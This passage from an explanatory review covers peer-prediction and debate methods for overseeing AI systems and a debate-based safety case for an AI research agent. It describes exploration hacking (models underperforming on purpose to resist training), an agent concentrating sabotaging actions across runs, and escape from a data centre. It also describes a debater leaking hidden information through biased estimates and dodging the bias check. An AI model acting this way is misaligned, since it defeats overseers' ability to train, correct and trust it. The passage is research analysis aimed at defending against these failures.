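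Under the rule, a reviewer can even lose reward by becoming more accurate. Suppose two reviewers make identical mistakes, and one of them then learns to judge every program correctly. Its agreement with its partner falls from 100% of programs to 80%, so its reward falls from 0.50 to 0.30. Training on that reward would push it back towards the shared mistakes.

Reviewers could also earn 0.50 by reporting a defect whenever a program is longer than the median, even if length has nothing to do with defects. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) suggest a simpler scheme for such cases. A trusted evaluator checks some of the reports. Reporters are paid for accuracy on those and receive a fixed amount for the rest. The paper proves that this gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction rules while requiring fewer checks. Dasgupta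 and Ghosh had objected that checking enough reports to motivate people would be too wasteful. That objection matters less for AI systems, because raising their rewards costs nothing, but the scheme still requires someone who can check at least some of the work.

Running one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) proposes a rule that replaces the second reviewer with further runs of the first. If two runs on the same program disagree, the reward is −1. If they agree, the model reviews other programs until an answer matches the first one, and the reward is the number of tries minus one.

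A reviewer that always says "no defect" earns 0 under this rule. A reviewer whose errors vary randomly from run to run earns 0.36 if it is right 80% of the time. A reviewer that is right on 80% of programs but repeats the same errors in every run earns 1. The rule measures how much a reviewer's answers reveal about which program it is reviewing, and a consistent mistake can reveal as much as a correct answer.

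Wrong rewards do less harm when they don't favour the same kind of response on every question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that randomly reversing up to 30% of correct labels didn't change the direction of a model's updates, because the errors averaged out over many questions. Rewards that consistently favoured confident or common answers did worse.

### Experiments with language models

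Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had three models with about seven billion parameters each judge another model's answers. For each pair of judges, they computed

ad − bc

on two batches of questions and multiplied the results. Here a and d count the questions on which both judges said "correct" or both said "incorrect", and b and c count the two kinds of disagreement. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0. According to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), no useful rule can work for every possible relationship between the reports with three or fewer shared questions. With four or five yes-or-no questions, this formula leads to the only rule that can.

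The judges adjusted their verdicts over ten rounds, with no change to the models' weights. Their majority vote then reached 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, it reached 70.7%, compared with 60.0%.

These results show better accuracy, but not that the models learned to be honest, since none had a reason to lie. The judges' MMLU scores ranged from 42.4% to 62.7% beforehand and ended within one point of one another, so the judges may mainly have pooled their opinions. The proof also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. The researchers justify this by running the judges separately, but judges trained on similar data can still make the same mistakes.

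Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested whether peer prediction could make a deceptive model truthful again. In their method, a third model, called the expert, estimates how likely another participant's answer is before and after reading the answer under review. That answer's score is

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

The score is high when an answer helps the expert predict what others will say.

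The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the high-scoring answer to the low-scoring one. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. A model with seven billion parameters, used as an ordinary judge, worked less well.

This is good evidence that peer prediction can train a model to be more truthful, but the model was recovering knowledge it already had. The same training barely changed an ordinary Llama model. Three of the four participants supplying answers were also honest. In a separate test with a larger expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. A smaller expert was less affected, possibly because it couldn't solve the problems itself and had to rely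 more on the answers it read.

The scores were also unreliable in some subjects. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Prelec's method to make a small model, SmolLM3-3B, less likely to tell users what they want to hear. For each true-or-false question, a user stated an opinion and the model wrote 64 responses, which served as the panel. Each included an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true".

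After training, the share of test answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The model had learned to keep its answers consistent, but all 64 responses came from the same model, so the reward couldn't correct an error they shared.

The method worked less well on the four other models the researchers tried. Three showed no significant change on this test. The fourth, Phi-3, eventually gave the same answer to everything, so the researchers used a version from earlier in its training. It is also unclear why the method worked on the original model, because rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much, which the theory doesn't explain.

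### Choosing between peer prediction and debate

Peer prediction has no judge for a persuasive model to mislead, but it needs reviewers with independent information. Debate can work even when most reviewers are wrong, if one of them can show the judge why. If nine reviewers miss a bug and the tenth finds it, a rule that rewards agreement will usually penalise the tenth. In a debate, the tenth reviewer could win by showing the judge an input that makes the program fail.

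Critics need evidence as well as an instruction to disagree. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions that a model answered the same way eight times. These unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time on one set of questions and 79.0% of the time on a much harder set. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it counter-evidence from a search overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong ones, depending on the set of questions, and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Peer prediction would have rewarded the wrong answers for agreeing, but a critic with the same evidence could have challenged some of them.

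How well agreement indicates a correct answer also depends on the task. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that choosing answers by agreement among different models gave 56.7% accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 36.7% when one model voted on its own answers. But *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from polling models on five benchmarks that lack a convenient way to check answers, even at 25 times the cost of asking once. Models that get a mathematics problem wrong often give different answers, but they may share the same misconception about a fact.

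Peer prediction therefore works best for large batches of similar questions with short answers, such as labelling images or rating the severity of bugs, where reviewers have different sources of information. Prelec's version can also be used for opinions and personal experiences, which no judge could check. Debate is better for a single difficult claim that may depend on one checkable fact, such as whether a particular program has a security flaw. A developer with many programs to review could use peer prediction to score the reviewers and hold debates about the programs they disagree on. The developer should also send a random sample of unanimous verdicts to debate, since reviewers who all make the same mistake won't disagree.

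## What else must hold before debate can support a claim that a system is safe?

A developer can reward honest answers throughout training and still not know whether the resulting system is safe to use. To show that it is, developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They don't think current techniques are enough to make the argument convincing, and they wrote the sketch partly to find out what was missing.

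Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by faking data or reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre on questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days. After perhaps 12 hours, it sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre.

The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate, so that it plays close to the best possible strategy.
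2. An agent that plays this well is mostly honest, which here means that it gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The agent stays that honest once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

### Has training explored enough?

To support the first claim, a developer would need a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play close to optimally, and evidence that further training no longer improves their play. But play can also stop improving because debaters never try the best strategies. If a critic can expose a certain kind of faked data but never does, training can't reinforce that behavior, and debaters who use the faked data keep winning.

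A model is exploration hacking when it holds back in this way to influence its own training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that models fine-tuned to underperform on certain tasks could keep underperforming despite reinforcement learning meant to bring out their full ability.

Buhl and colleagues therefore want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters couldn't earn much more reward with strategies they haven't tried. The developer wouldn't have to define or detect scheming, only estimate how much reward the debaters are missing. Nobody yet knows how to provide such a guarantee. One idea is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward barely falls, the proposer was probably already playing well. This test works only if the critic explores properly, so it could miss a case where both debaters hold back.

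An exploration guarantee also helps only if the reward is accurate. If the judge is easy to fool, a debater that explores more will find more ways to fool it.

### Does good play lead to correct answers?

The agent's answers are too hard to check directly, so to assess the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process in which every argument and counterargument is spelled out and human judges, or a model of them, rule on each one. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process is usually right.

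For the first part, Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to stop debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments. Its proof covers only stable arguments, and nobody knows how many research questions have them. Buhl and colleagues expect the protocol to give no answer when an argument isn't stable, which would make it less useful but not less safe.

The second part has less support. Researchers often can't fully explain why an experiment looks promising, so even an exhaustive debate might miss some truths. A debater might also get a falsehood accepted by using a word in different senses in different branches of the debate. Prover-estimator debate lacks the cross-examination that can expose this trick.

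The judges may be wrong too. Random errors should average out over training, but biases the judges have in common won't. One source of such bias is judges' existing beliefs, which Carro and colleagues describe as a well-documented influence on verdicts. Developers could measure these biases in trial debates on questions with known answers, though the results might not carry over to other questions. They would also have to show that the model standing in for human judges represents their views faithfully and doesn't collude with the debaters.

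### How many mistakes are too many?

Buhl and colleagues would keep training the agent while it is in use so that it stays honest. Debates would cover every answer and action, and the developer would update the agent at regular intervals. The evidence for the third claim would be that these updates happen often enough, that they reach every copy of the agent, and that the agent can't disable them.

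Correcting the agent through regular updates works only in a low-stakes setting, where little can go wrong before the next update. If one decision can do at most ρ worth of damage and the agent makes k decisions between updates, then ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. For example, if a bad decision wastes at most $500 of computing time and the developer updates the agent every 100 decisions, the agent can waste at most $50,000 between updates. But if a single decision could let the agent escape from the data centre, the next update might come too late.

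The fourth claim requires an estimate of how many bad actions it would take to do serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in each run, one action in a thousand is bad, and sabotaging a paper takes five bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, about two runs in a million will contain enough of them to sabotage the paper. If one bad action were enough, about 18% of runs would.

An agent that wanted to cause harm would concentrate its mistakes rather than spread them at random. For example, it could take five bad actions in 4% of runs and none in the others, with the same average error rate. A low average error rate is therefore not enough unless the developer can also stop the agent from doing this. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs, but copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating.

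Buhl and colleagues would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed them all. However, a paper with a flaw that the judge can't recognise could pass every time.

One proposal for high-stakes settings is to debate several possible actions before the agent takes any of them. Those who suggest it are far from confident that this would be enough.

### Winning with selected truths

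A paper can also mislead its readers without stating anything false. Holland and colleagues examined this problem with the Australian AI Safety Institute in September 2026. They distinguish a debater's task objective, which the protocol rewards, from its latent objective, which is any other effect it pursues through the exchange.

Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the proposer also wants people to blame neglected maintenance. The proposer can win by choosing accurate evidence of danger that also points to poor maintenance. The critic has little reason to mention other causes, because they wouldn't change the verdict.

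Holland and colleagues proved a result about a narrower version of this problem, using the doubly-efficient protocol, in which the proposer estimates a probability at each step. The proposer knows the answer to some unrelated yes-or-no question. It raises every estimate by a small amount Δ if the answer is yes and lowers every estimate by Δ if it is no. As long as

Δ < 1/(16d),

an honest critic won't normally catch the bias. Here d is about 150 times K, the measure of how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. The proposer's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the procedure would answer "yes" if carried out honestly.

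Each biased estimate reveals very little, but the information accumulates. Over T steps, the amount disclosed is at least proportional to

h × min(1, Δ²T),

where h measures how uncertain the answer was at the start. Until the disclosure approaches its limit, twice as many steps guarantee twice as much disclosure, and twice the bias guarantees four times as much.

The leak can still be slow. If K is 1, the bias must be less than about 0.04 percentage points. If every step is close to a coin flip, a reader would need roughly four million steps to tell with 95% accuracy whether the estimates had been raised or lowered. The theorem also measures only how much information the transcript contains, not whether that information would change anyone's mind or do harm.

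The partial remedy described earlier lets the critic challenge a consistent bias across the last W estimates, and it catches a bias of at least 1/(d√W). A proposer with such a bias wins less than 1% of the time, while an honest proposer with a true claim still wins at least 60%. W must be more than 256 to catch the small biases covered by the theorem. A proposer could also evade the check by alternating between high and low estimates in a prearranged pattern, which would keep the average close to the truth.

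Nobody has an equivalent check for ordinary prose, where the bias lies in what a debater emphasises or leaves out. The safety case has the same gap, because Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. They acknowledge that an agent could sabotage research over a long period with true but subtly misleading statements.

### Research without an answer key

In mathematics, a verdict is correct if it matches the answer key, but there is no answer key for whether an experiment on a small model is useful evidence about a larger one. Buhl and colleagues count a verdict as correct if people would reach it after considering every argument on both sides. This is only a proxy for the truth, since experts can share a mistake.

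*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether until later experiments showed they were wrong. If a similar mistake led a developer to release a dangerous AI system, there might be no chance to correct it.

Three of the paper's four authors also wrote the safety-case sketch, but in this paper they doubt that existing debate protocols can handle such research. Splitting a hard judgment into smaller ones helps only if people judge the smaller ones more reliably, and nobody knows how often that is true. The protocols also lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

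Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten studies then find no sign of it. Each study would clear a safe model every time and a dangerous one half the time. If the studies are independent, the probability should fall to about 0.01%. If they all depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, it should fall only to about 5%. A debate could confirm that each study was done properly and still leave the developer far too confident, if the developer wrongly treats the studies as independent.

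Researchers can test a protocol on judgment tasks only if they have some other way to find the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two:

- **Use questions that experts can answer and others can't.** Non-experts judge the debates, and the researchers compare their verdicts with the experts' answers. This doesn't reveal mistakes that the experts share.
- **Use finished research that the model hasn't seen.** The researchers choose projects completed after the model's training data ends, then test whether debate leads to the conclusions that later work supported.

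In their August 2026 post, the DeepMind researchers propose a third method: training a small model with a small judge, then having a more powerful model assess the results. The larger model could still share the smaller ones' blind spots.

Researchers can also plant errors in real work. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether debate helped AI judges tell real AI safety projects from subtly sabotaged versions. Debate gave little or no benefit over a single judge. Using many agents that each looked for one possible kind of sabotage worked better, raising the chance of rating a random sabotaged project as more suspicious than a random honest one by about nine percentage points, although that gain could be due to chance. The work is unfinished, but it is one of the most direct tests so far of the use that Buhl and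 colleagues have in mind.

A single AI checker can already be very good at finding known types of error. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on economics papers that evaluate government policies. On papers with a single error, the share of errors found rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with the best model of July 2026. Finding such errors is a different skill from judging whether a body of sound research supports its conclusion.

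Developers can also automate research whose results are easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers on the same benchmarks. Benchmark scores showed whether each method worked, so no judge had to weigh arguments.

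### What developers and institutes have reported

Developers have reported everyday use of critics but not of full debates. As described earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic use AI critics to review changes to their own code. Both have published figures on how engineers respond to the critics' comments, but these figures do not show that a critic would expose a model that was trying to hide something.

Google DeepMind has reported training models through debate, but only in experiments on competition mathematics. Kenton and colleagues don't report using debate to train a released model. They plan to extend debate to tasks without clear answers and to reduce the critic's attempts to manipulate the judge. The future work listed in the paper also includes testing whether debate reduces scheming, sycophancy and deception.

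Public institutes have mainly funded and analysed the research. In March 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute said it wanted to fund improvements to debate and other alignment methods. Its researchers published the safety-case sketch two months later and their more doubtful paper in May 2026. Irving, a co-author of both, has since become chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of a public discussion that August. He says Resolution is pursuing several approaches to making superintelligent AI safe.
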